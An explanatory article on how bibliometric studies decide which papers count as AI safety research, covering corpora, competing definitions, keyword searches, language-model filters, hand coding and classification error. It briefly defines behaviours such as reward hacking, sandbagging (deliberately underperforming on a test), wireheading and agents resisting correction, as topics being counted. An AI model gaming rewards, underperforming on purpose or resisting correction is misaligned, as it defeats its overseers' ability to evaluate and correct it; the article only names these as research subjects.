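# How bibliometric studies decide which papers count as AI safety research

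## What has to be decided before safety papers can be counted

A bibliometric study measures research by counting publications and analysing their metadata, such as dates, venues and authors' affiliations. Several groups have used this method to estimate how much of the work on artificial intelligence (AI) deals with safety, broadly the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. They need a rule for deciding which papers count as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that the field has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the leading research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs in it.

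Published estimates of safety's share of AI research are hard to compare because they cover different papers and years and define safety differently. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data through 2023, ETO put the share at about 2%, the same as in its previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, found 8.3% among the papers accepted that year at ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The post's figure is higher even though its definition is narrower. It counts only work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, whereas ETO calls its own definition "very broad". For 2023, the last year in ETO's data, the post gives only 1.5%.

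### The four choices

Anyone counting safety papers has to make four choices. They have to choose a corpus, which is the full set of papers to search, and define safety. They also have to choose how to apply the definition (for example, with a keyword list, human coders, a trained classifier or a language model) and how much of each paper to read (the title, the abstract or the whole text).

The corpora differ widely. ETO uses the articles with English titles and abstracts from a collection of hundreds of millions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, including workshops. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, took 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences, excluding workshops. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers only what Anthropic,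 Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and ends up with 80 papers.

Studies also have to decide whether to count preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Roytburg and Miller exclude them because nobody has reviewed them and because a paper that later appears at a conference would be counted twice. But excluding preprints can leave out a lot of research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), who searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for *AI Safety for Everyone*, acknowledge that safety research often appears first as a preprint and that much of the discussion happens on forums that such databases don't cover. The choice of venues also affects some topics far more than others. Leaving out three specialist ethics conferences would remove only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data, but about a third of the ethics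 papers.

The corpus also supplies the denominator of any percentage. ETO's *New features* explains that there is no universally accepted way to identify an "AI article" either, so a figure like "2% of AI research" depends on how both safety papers and AI papers are classified.

The number of papers largely determines the method. ETO notes that experts can sort a few dozen papers but not millions, and keyword lists are unreliable because researchers' vocabulary changes. Keywords can also be ambiguous, which is why Silva and Oduro used a language model. They give the examples of "alignment", which may refer to human values or to fitting one image onto another, and "bias", which may be social or statistical.

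Researchers must also decide how much of each paper to read. Most of the large studies use only titles and abstracts, so they measure how authors present their work and miss papers that discuss a safety problem only in the body. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened 2,783 papers by title and abstract, then read the full text of those that passed and kept 383. Because many papers say something about safety somewhere, anyone reading full texts must also decide how much is enough. ETO requires safety to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article does not qualify. Silva and Oduro rated safety in each paper as a side note, a co-equal goal or the primary goal. Dropping the side notes removed 31% of the safety papers that had passed their first screen.

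### Safety, security, ethics and reliability

A study has to separate AI safety from three closely related topics. One is security, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes from safety by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, from causes such as design flaws, unfamiliar conditions or badly specified goals, while security concerns deliberate attacks. The paper's example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental corruption. But somebody who alters the message can also recompute the checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car that cannot see in a sudden downpour has a safety problem, while a car whose GPS signal a hacker has faked has a security problem.

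AI ethics, as Silva and Oduro define it, studies the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to social systems that encode old inequities. Researchers in both fields want to understand opaque models and keep humans in charge of them. Reliability research, the most technical of the neighbouring fields, covers robustness, uncertainty estimates and explanations for models that do one narrow job or are already in use.

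A typical safety paper tests whether a language model pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A typical security paper shows how to copy a company's model by sending it queries. An ethics paper might compare the error rates of face analysis software across groups of people. A reliability paper might check whether an image classifier's confidence scores still indicate how likely it is to be right when the photographs are blurry.

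Many papers do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Lin and colleagues assign a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to make a language model ignore its safety training, to security because the attack is deliberate. But the result is harmful output, which safety training exists to prevent. Qi, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that successful attacks can cause the very behaviour that safety work tries to rule out. Intent is a clear criterion in principle but hard to apply, because a coder who has only an abstract often cannot tell whose intent is at issue. Sorting by intent also departs from influential usage, since the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues note. In Chinese, a single word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety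 and security.

### Broad and frontier definitions

Most counting studies use some version of either a broad or a frontier definition of AI safety. The broad definition includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias in any AI system, while the frontier definition includes only work on misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems.

ETO's definition is the main broad one. It covers research that directly helps AI systems do their intended job under real-world conditions, with few harmful side effects. That includes robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, undesired bias, monitoring and testing. The definition excludes philosophical argument about what fairness means, general improvements in accuracy, most privacy-preserving machine learning, bibliometric studies of AI safety, and the use of AI against dangers that exist without it, such as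 crime. ETO chose a broad definition to cover many plausible ones at once, and it warns readers with a more specific idea of safety that its figures may describe a different body of research.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue on philosophical grounds for a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but show that in practice the field often treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. They want a concept that explains what established safety research has in common and also helps to reduce harm. The field's boundaries can affect harm because they influence which work gets priority and which experts policymakers consult. They argue that their definition still excludes much work on AI because that work has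 other aims, such as asking whether a use of power is legitimate or getting justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that tying safety to human extinction may exclude researchers who approach the subject differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the extinction forecasts. As evidence that the field is broad, they report that noise and outliers in data were the most common risk in the papers they reviewed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because "robust" was one of their search terms and would bring in papers on that risk.

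One argument for the frontier definition is that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety", which Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede even though they oppose the definition. It also suits particular research questions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* set out to describe work on large-scale misuse and accidents, so counting papers on noisy images would not have helped. Silva and Oduro add that developers' own safety frameworks use this definition to decide which risks trigger action, and that it keeps ordinary gains in reliability from passing as progress on safety.

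Silva and Oduro argue that the definition they adopt leaves out harm to Black people, and they apply it to measure what it leaves out. They acknowledge that this risks circularity, because if the rules assign social bias to ethics, finding research on race under ethics proves little. They therefore added measures that do not depend on the label, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm.

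Silva and Oduro use "frontier" more broadly than the word suggests. They count interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, even when it uses a toy model, as long as the insight is general. The table shows how three sets of rules treat the same kinds of paper.

| Subject of the paper | Lin and colleagues | Silva and Oduro | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of a language model | security | safety | safety |
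| Attacks on a narrow image classifier | security | reliability | safety |
| A narrow image classifier's errors on noisy photographs | safety | reliability | safety |
| Social bias in a language model | safety | usually ethics | safety |
| Privacy-preserving training | security | ethics | usually not safety |

The three do not all agree on any row. A study can reduce this problem by reporting the neighbouring classes separately, as Silva and Oduro do, so that readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability papers to the count.

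### How errors distort a count

Even with a settled definition, the method used to apply it misclassifies some papers. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 AI papers, of which 200 are about safety under the study's definition. The base rate, or true share of safety papers, is 2%. A classifier sorts the corpus as follows.

| | About safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safety | 160 | 98 | 258 |
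| Not labelled safety | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real safety papers that the classifier finds (160 of 200, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety (98 of 9,800, or 1%). Precision is the share of its safety labels that are correct (160 of 258, or 62%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.70. F1 is low if either precision or recall is poor.

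All of these measures require papers whose correct labels are known, which usually means that people have labelled some by hand, and people disagree. Raw agreement overstates their consistency because some of it is due to chance. Two coders who each picked 2% of papers at random would agree on 96% of the corpus, because both would leave most papers out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing observed agreement minus chance agreement by one minus chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Between the classifier above and the correct labels, agreement is 98.6%, chance agreement is 95.5% and kappa is 0.69, which is "substantial" on the usual scale. When one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. Silva and Oduro's two language models, for example, agreed on 85% of papers about whether safety or ethics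 was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. Neither raw agreement nor kappa detects errors that coders make in common because they share a misconception.

If 2% of the papers in a corpus are about AI safety, a classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other papers will report a share of 2.58%. The overcount arises because there are 49 times as many other papers as safety papers. If the false positive rate doubles to 2%, precision, the share of flagged papers that are about safety, falls from 62% to 45%. With a base rate of 20%, the original classifier would have a precision of 95%, and it would count too few safety papers instead of too many. Accuracy on a balanced test set, half safety and half not, is therefore little guide to performance on a real corpus.

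The total can also be correct even if many of the papers counted are not safety papers. A worse classifier, with 50% recall and 100 false positives, would report the correct total of 200, but half of those papers would be mistakes.

Classification errors also distort comparisons. If the invented corpus were split between two countries with 5,000 papers each, and one had 150 safety papers and the other 50, the original classifier would count about 169 and 90. The first country's threefold lead would shrink to less than twofold, even though the classifier treats both countries' papers identically.

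In principle, a study can correct for these errors by subtracting the false positive rate from the reported share and dividing the result by recall minus the false positive rate. With a reported share of 2.58%, a false positive rate of 1% and recall of 80%, the calculation is (2.58 − 1) / (80 − 1), which gives the true share of 2%. But the false positive rate is hard to measure precisely enough. In a check of 400 papers from outside safety, a rate of 1% would produce about four mistakes, and a rate of 0.5% or 2% could also produce four by chance.

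## Finding safety papers with keyword lists

The simplest way to find safety papers in a large corpus is to search for words that safety researchers use. Most keyword studies start with a query, which joins words and phrases with AND and OR, and run it on a database such as Scopus, a large commercial index of academic publications. For example, a search for "reward hacking" AND "AI" returns every record that contains both terms. (Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.)

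Researchers then choose which parts of each record to search. If they search titles, abstracts and keywords, they find papers that use the term prominently. A search of all fields in Scopus also covers the reference list, so a paper can match just because it cites another paper with the term in its title. This wider search finds safety papers that use different terms, but also papers that mention safety research only in passing.

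The researchers then read a sample of the results. If too many are irrelevant, they can drop a term, replace it with a longer phrase or require a second word alongside it. These changes usually raise precision and lower recall. The researchers can see the gain in precision but not the loss of recall, because the papers that a query misses do not appear in its results. To measure recall, they need a separate set of papers already known to be about safety.

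Keyword searches take little work, and two people who run the same query on the same database on the same day get the same papers. Readers can often tell from the published query what a study leaves out, but it is much harder to work out why a human coder or a language model rejected a particular paper.

### Wrong matches and missed papers

Many words that safety researchers use have other meanings in machine learning. For example, "alignment" can mean fitting one image onto another or how well a picture matches its description. Even *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites work on "text-image alignment". Searching for "AI alignment" avoids most of these papers but misses those whose authors write about "aligning language models" instead.

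"Bias" is a worse keyword because its technical meanings are so common. It can mean statistical bias or the constant that each unit in a neural network adds to its input. Language models can confuse these meanings too. Silva and Oduro found that their model had wrongly kept some papers on statistical bias.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, left "bias" out of their keywords for this reason. To find out which risks AI researchers and companies pay attention to, they searched conference papers and companies' technical reports on their models. In the reports, they checked by hand whether each keyword appeared in the relevant sense. They could not do that for thousands of papers, so they looked through some of the results and made the terms more specific, for example by replacing "child" with "child abuse". They estimated that about 12% of papers at the main machine learning and language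 processing conferences in 2025 were about safety, up from about 9% in 2022.

Nobody knows how many of those matches are wrong. The printed keywords include "risk", which in learning theory means a model's expected error, and "dependence", which is also a statistical term. Chalkidis and Søgaard say they care about the trend and not the precise numbers, but errors can distort a trend too. If wrong matches accounted for six percentage points of the reported share in both years, the real share would have doubled, from 3% to 6%, while the reported share rose by only a third. The reported share could also have grown faster than the real one if authors have become more likely to mention harm or risk in papers about something else.

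Keyword searches also miss safety papers that do not use the expected words. One example is "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", a 2018 paper on training AI systems to do tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, discuss it as work on value alignment, but a search of titles for "safety" or "alignment" would not find it.

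### Two studies using Scopus

Juric and colleagues were among the first to measure the field by counting papers. They covered 1985 to 2019 and defined safety broadly, with technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy as its three branches. No single phrase would find papers on all of these topics, so they wrote thirteen queries, most of them for a single subfield. The table shows seven of the queries.

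| Subfield | Query |
|---|---|
| General | "AI safety" OR "safe AI" |
| Value alignment | ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics" |
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Safe exploration | "AI" AND "safe exploration" |
| Interpretability | ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence" |
| Policy | "AI policy" OR "AI governance" |
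| Privacy | "privacy" AND ("AI" OR "artificial intelligence") |

The researchers adjusted their Scopus queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, a share they called "purity" (precision). They then ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar, but the 90% figure applies only to Scopus. They did not measure recall.

Juric and colleagues had to narrow some of their queries to reach 90%. "Alignment problem" alone would match papers from many fields, so the value alignment query also requires "artificial" and "ethics". It would miss a technical paper on alignment that never mentions ethics, even in its references. For most subfields they searched all fields, but for privacy they searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, presumably because the word is so common elsewhere.

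One study dropped verifiability, which concerns whether one can prove that a system meets its specification, because every query it tried returned too many irrelevant papers. Its count therefore has no category for that research. When queries are tuned only for precision, a subfield with ambiguous vocabulary can disappear from the results, however much research exists.

The main finding was that safety research had grown strongly since 2015, and that interpretability, including work on explainable AI, had driven most of the growth. That result depends heavily on the broad word "interpretability". *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical safety papers, 249, and 929 documents had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword. Fuzzy systems reason with rules that can be partly true, and their designers were calling them interpretable long before most people had heard of AI safety. These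 papers may well fit a broad definition that includes all explainability research, but few of their authors would have thought they were working on safety.

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025), a study from Malaysia, used a single query, TITLE-ABS-KEY("AI Safety" OR "safe AI"), which searches titles, abstracts and keywords for either phrase. Juric and colleagues used the same two phrases in their general query, but they searched more fields and ran twelve other queries. The Malaysian study found 608 records from 1995 to June 2025, including 198 from 2024.

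The United States led with 227 records, followed by the United Kingdom with 115, Germany with 55 and China with 49. Azmi and colleagues conclude that Western countries dominate the field. But their query finds only papers that use one of two English phrases, so a low count could mean either that a country does little safety research or that its researchers use other terms for it.

The query also misses most safety research in the West. Only 17 of the 608 records come from the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller found 1,038 NeurIPS papers on safety or ethics between 2020 and 2024. Even if only a quarter of those were about safety, the query's two phrases would have matched fewer than one in ten of them.

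With so few records, a single author can change the rankings. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie as the most productive institutions, with 25 publications each, and Louisville's Roman Yampolskiy is the most productive author, also with 25. The total also includes an erratum and 15 "conference reviews" (database entries for whole volumes of proceedings), which are not research papers.

The two studies illustrate the trade-off between precision and recall. A paper with "AI safety" in its abstract is very likely to be about AI safety, so the narrow query probably has high precision. But most safety researchers name their specific topic instead. Adding those topics to the query raises recall and also brings in papers that use the same terms in other senses.

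### Adding a language model as a second filter

Roytburg and Miller tried to avoid this trade-off by using a long keyword list to find candidates and a language model to reject the wrong ones. To measure how often safety and ethics researchers work together, they needed to find papers from both fields among the 102,329 in their corpus.

They took their keywords from surveys of each field and had two graduate researchers, one from each field, review them. They report 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, although the lists in their appendix contain 81 and 82. The safety list includes specialist terms such as "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to accept correction) and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test), as well as broader ones such as "interpretability" and "out-of-distribution". It also includes "testing" and "validation", which can appear in a paper on almost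 any kind of machine learning. The ethics list includes "trustworthy AI" and "marginalization", which is also the term in probability theory for summing over the values of a variable.

To test the keywords, they labelled 225 papers by hand. They drew 75 safety papers and 75 ethics papers from the surveys and another 75, on neither subject, from NeurIPS. The safety keywords matched 68 of the 75 safety papers (90.7% recall), and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers. Recall is probably lower for safety and ethics papers in general, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, and a survey is likely to cite papers that share its vocabulary.

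They also report false positive rates of 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords, and these are hard to interpret. They do not say which papers they used to calculate the 41.3%. It could be 31 of the 75 unrelated papers or 62 of the 150 papers that were not about safety, including the ethics papers, since both fractions come to 41.3%.

Neither possibility fits the rest of their results. If 41.3% of unrelated papers matched a safety keyword, the safety list alone would have matched about 6,400 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers in the corpus. Only 1,970, or 12.8%, matched a keyword from either list. At that rate, about 10 of the 75 unrelated papers should have matched, but 31 did.

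Suppose the rate covers all 150 papers. If about 10 of the false positives were unrelated papers, the other 52 would be ethics papers, so about 69% of the ethics papers in the test would have matched a safety keyword. But in the final dataset, only 17% of the papers that matched an ethics keyword also matched a safety keyword.

Roytburg and Miller may have used a longer keyword list in the test than in their search of the corpus, or matched the words more loosely. The version they published in July 2026 links to their code and filtered data, which may help settle the question. Until someone settles it, the 41.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ordinary machine learning papers match a list of safety keywords.

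They considered the rate too high, whatever its exact value, and added the second filter. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, the title and abstract of every paper that matched a keyword, in batches of eight. In the prompt, they told the model to ignore the mere presence of keywords and decide whether the paper's main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics. They also told it to reject papers that only apply AI to another field, papers on ordinary cybersecurity, and surveys or datasets that contribute nothing new to safety or ethics. For each paper, the model returned a decision, a category, a confidence score and a short reason.

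The keywords reduced the corpus from 102,329 papers to 11,831, and the language model reduced those to 6,442. The table gives the figures for each source. The ACL Anthology is an archive of language processing papers, and the last three conferences specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning.

| Source | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
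|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 | 112 | 97% |
| Total as reported | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 54% |

The middle column actually adds up to 11,746, but this small discrepancy does not affect the final count. The differences between conferences are harder to explain. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML publish similar research, yet NeurIPS papers were more than twice as likely to match a keyword. The model then kept nearly all the ICLR matches but only about half of the NeurIPS matches. It is hard to see how a list that includes "testing" and "validation" could be almost perfect at one conference and wrong half the time at another.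 Roytburg and Miller describe a single procedure for all the conferences, but the keyword search may have worked differently for some of them.

If the keyword filter was stricter for ICLR and ICML papers, it probably missed some safety papers from those conferences. The language model could not have recovered them because it only processed papers that matched a keyword, so the whole method's recall could not exceed that of the keywords. But the filter reduced the number of abstracts the model had to process from 102,000 to about 12,000.

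To check the model, two annotators classified 120 of the same papers themselves, 40 each from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, and agreement with the model of 0.91 for one and 0.94 for the other. However, it also gives the number of papers behind the kappa as 111, and 111 out of 120 is exactly 92.5%, so the figure looks like raw agreement, with no correction for chance. If each annotator had accepted half of the papers, kappa would be (0.925 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.85, which is still high.

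The check is good evidence that the model applied the prompt much as a person would. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check gives no evidence about papers the keywords missed. Only the earlier test with papers from the surveys does.

### Scoring papers as safety, ethics or mixed

Roytburg and Miller prompted the model to label each paper as safety or ethics, but they went back to the keywords to sort the papers they had kept. Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. An abstract that mentions "red teaming", "guardrails" and "hate speech" matches two safety keywords and one ethics keyword, so it scores 0.67 and counts as mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and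 609 mixed ones.

This brings back some of the problems that the language model was supposed to solve. If a paper about discrimination in hiring matched only one keyword, "validation", the model would keep it because it is about ethics, and the score would then classify it as pure safety. The lists also overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so any abstract that contains the first also contains the second and is classified as mixed, even if it has nothing to do with ethics.

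The 2,874 papers are therefore papers on safety or ethics that matched only safety keywords, which is not quite the same as papers about safety. Silva and Oduro later re-labelled many of the papers in this dataset under a narrower definition and found some that used safety vocabulary in another sense, such as work on "conservative" reinforcement learning.

### Research that is not in the database

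Better keywords don't help when a paper is missing from the database. Databases often miss preprints and forum posts, and Juric and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided not to publish most of their research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, dealt with part of this problem by searching by researcher instead of by keyword. They already had 383 papers from a database search for their earlier review. They then went through the publications of 35 safety labs and of individual researchers named in previous surveys, and picked out the safety papers by hand using the same criteria as before. This added 1,397 papers, more than three times the original number. Some of the increase is newer research, so it does not measure how much the original search had missed. They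 left out blog posts, which usually lack the metadata that a bibliometric study needs.

Searching by a list of labs and researchers finds safety papers whatever words they use, but the results depend on who is on the list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias. Nearly all the organisations they name are Western, and the only Chinese ones are at Tsinghua University. This matters less for their comparison of the topics that safety and ethics researchers study than it would for a comparison of countries.

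## Selecting and coding papers by hand

A keyword search can show that a paper contains the word "robust", but not why its authors wanted a robust system. To learn a paper's purpose, someone has to read at least its abstract. Coding means having a reader, called a coder, assign each paper to a category according to written rules.

### The procedure

A research team can't read a whole corpus, so it starts with a pool of candidate papers, which may come from a keyword search, a company's website or a list of known researchers. The team writes rules for which candidates to include, tries them on a small batch, and rewrites any rule that coders interpreted in different ways.

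Two or more coders then apply the final rules to the same papers without seeing each other's decisions. Before discussing any paper, they measure their agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa. Discussion would resolve nearly all their disagreements, so measuring agreement afterward would not show whether the rules were clear.

Last, the coders settle their disagreements. They can talk until they agree, ask a third person to decide, or follow a fixed rule such as keeping every paper that either coder accepted. This step can change the count a lot. Suppose two coders screen 200 candidates. Both accept 30 papers, the first alone accepts another 12, the second alone another 8, and both reject the remaining 150. They agree on 90% of the papers and kappa is 0.69, which is respectable. But the study will count 30 safety papers if it includes only those both coders accepted, and 50 if it includes every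 paper either of them accepted.

Coders also need categories if they want to say what kind of safety research a paper contains. They can take the categories from an existing scheme (deductive coding) or build them as they read (inductive coding). Inductive coding lets them notice topics that nobody expected, but another team could build different categories from the same papers, and a finding such as "most papers are about X" depends on how broadly the team defined X.

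### A review of peer-reviewed research

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed Kitchenham and Charters's 2007 guidelines for literature reviews in software engineering. They searched titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus. A record had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in an AI system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete". They finished searching on 1 November 2023 and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They found another 117 by snowballing, which means following citation links between papers, starting from 11 influential ones.

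The third requirement can't have excluded many papers, because its list of words includes "model", "data" and "system". Many machine learning abstracts contain both "robust" and "model", so a search this loose should have returned far more than the reported 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may have applied another limit that their description leaves out, in which case nobody else can reproduce their pool of candidates without knowing it.

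Three written rules excluded papers whose main subject was not AI, whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, or whose contribution applied only to one narrow use. These rules left 383 papers, about one in seven of the pool.

A keyword search could not apply the rule about motivation. A paper on training a classifier with mislabelled data would qualify if its authors wanted the classifier to be safe to use, but not if they only wanted a higher score. The rule also makes the count depend on how authors introduce their work, so two papers with the same method could be classified differently because only one mentions safety in its opening paragraph.

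Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh coded the 383 papers inductively, though they also drew on a scheme from the AI company DeepMind to classify risks. As they read each paper, they added their own keywords to those its authors had supplied, and merged and refined the keywords. They then used the keywords to sort the papers by method and by the risk each addressed. The table lists their eight types of risk, from most to least common.

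| Type of risk | Example of a problem studied |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | a classifier fails on corrupted or mislabelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | nobody can tell how an opaque model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | the designers get the system's requirements wrong |
| Lack of control enforcement | an agent's goals conflict with human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | an agent breaks safety constraints while it is learning |
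| Adversarial attacks | somebody alters an input or the training data to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | an agent modifies itself or resists correction |

Some of these categories overlap. Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, appears under both control enforcement and undesirable behaviour, and privacy violations appear under both monitoring and misspecification. Putting all the research on misaligned agents into one category would have produced a larger group than "undesirable behaviour", the smallest category here.

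Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use these results to support their case against tying AI safety to human extinction. They see AI safety as a continuation of older safety fields. They say research on noisy data is like reliability engineering, research on agents that must respect constraints is like control theory, and defending against attacks is like cybersecurity. They hope this view will bring in more people and funding, and say they do not want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

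Their review shows that many peer-reviewed papers written to make AI safe have nothing to do with extinction. The exact proportions are much less certain, because the pool contains few preprints and no forum posts, and research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI often appears in both. A different pool could have changed the order of the table.

In describing their method, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not report how many people coded each paper, any measure of agreement between coders, or a rule for settling disputes. They acknowledge that their choice of keywords introduces some bias, but they expect the effect to be minimal because there are so many papers. Having many papers does reduce the effect of careless slips, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that runs in the same direction for every paper, such as a tendency to see ordinary work on accuracy as work on safety.

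### Research at three AI companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covered a much smaller field. It examined which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing. Its researchers found candidate papers by searching the preprint repository arXiv for titles containing certain keywords and by collecting the papers that each company linked to on its own website.

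OpenAI's model GPT-4o then suggested categories for the papers, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions and changed some. For example, one paper was about "prover-verifier games", in which one model learns to write solutions that another model can check. GPT-4o labelled it as mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. The researchers moved it to a category for work on improving human feedback.

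Having a reviewer correct a model's suggestions takes less time than coding from scratch, but it does not replace a second coder. The reviewer has already seen the model's answer and may accept it in a doubtful case where someone coding from scratch would have chosen differently. Agreement between the model and the reviewer would therefore be higher than agreement between two people working separately.

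The bigger problem was that the pool of papers was incomplete. After the study came out, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability looked through the data and estimated that about half of the company's output on the subject was missing. The researchers asked for examples and found that most of the missing items had no matching keyword in the title and no link on the company's website. They acknowledged this as a limitation of their method.

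They decided not to add the missing papers because readers would naturally report gaps in the work they knew best, and adding the papers readers reported would have treated the companies inconsistently. The comparison may still be unfair, because a company whose researchers prefer unusual titles, or whose website lists fewer of its papers, will seem to do less safety research.

The researchers also let each company decide what counted as a paper. They included one of Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", which are collections of short research notes, because Anthropic called it a paper on its website. Google DeepMind may have a stricter standard. With only 80 papers in the final set, a few decisions like this can noticeably change a company's share.

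The reader could find these gaps because the researchers had published their list of papers. Another reader asked for a flow diagram, common in systematic reviews, showing how many candidates the researchers had removed at each step. The diagram would have made the method easier to follow, but it would not have revealed the missing papers, because it would have started with the candidates the search found.

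### Chinese papers on frontier safety

Beijing-based Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese research on the safety of the most capable AI systems. Under the rules it described in the Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, the database covered papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors, released between April 2023 and May 2024.

To qualify, a paper had to study frontier models, which Concordia took to mean mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were capable enough to count, but the older GPT-3 was not. Concordia wanted a clearly defined set of papers that it could be confident about, and it acknowledged that the rule excluded many papers relevant to safety because they studied smaller models. The rule is easier to apply than most because a coder can usually tell from the abstract which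 model the researchers tested, whereas deciding whether an experiment on a small model matters for the safety of larger ones takes expert judgement.

Concordia also excluded papers on military weapons and most of AI security, such as protecting a company's data or preventing the theft of a model. It included papers on attacks that make a frontier model misbehave, and on the use of such models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological or chemical weapons. It sorted the papers into predetermined categories based on the work of the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues: alignment, robustness, "systemic safety" (which includes watermarking and deepfake detection), and several kinds of monitoring.

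The full methodology is in a guide in the database. The report itself does not describe how Concordia found candidate papers, how many people coded each one or how often the coders agreed.

The restriction to frontier models affected one of the report's main findings, that Chinese researchers were doing relatively little work on the interpretability of these models. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that this was partly because much interpretability research uses smaller models. The finding is correct for frontier models, but it doesn't show that Chinese researchers neglected interpretability in general, because the restriction excluded much of the evidence.

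The number of papers rose quickly. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2025) extended the count to mid-December 2024. The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast notes, *Nathan Goes to China*, give a figure from the database for mid-2026.

| Period | Papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First seven months from April 2023 | 6 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| Following six months | nearly 15 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
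| 2023, from April | about 7 | Concordia AI's newsletter |
| 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI's newsletter |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 | The Cognitive Revolution |

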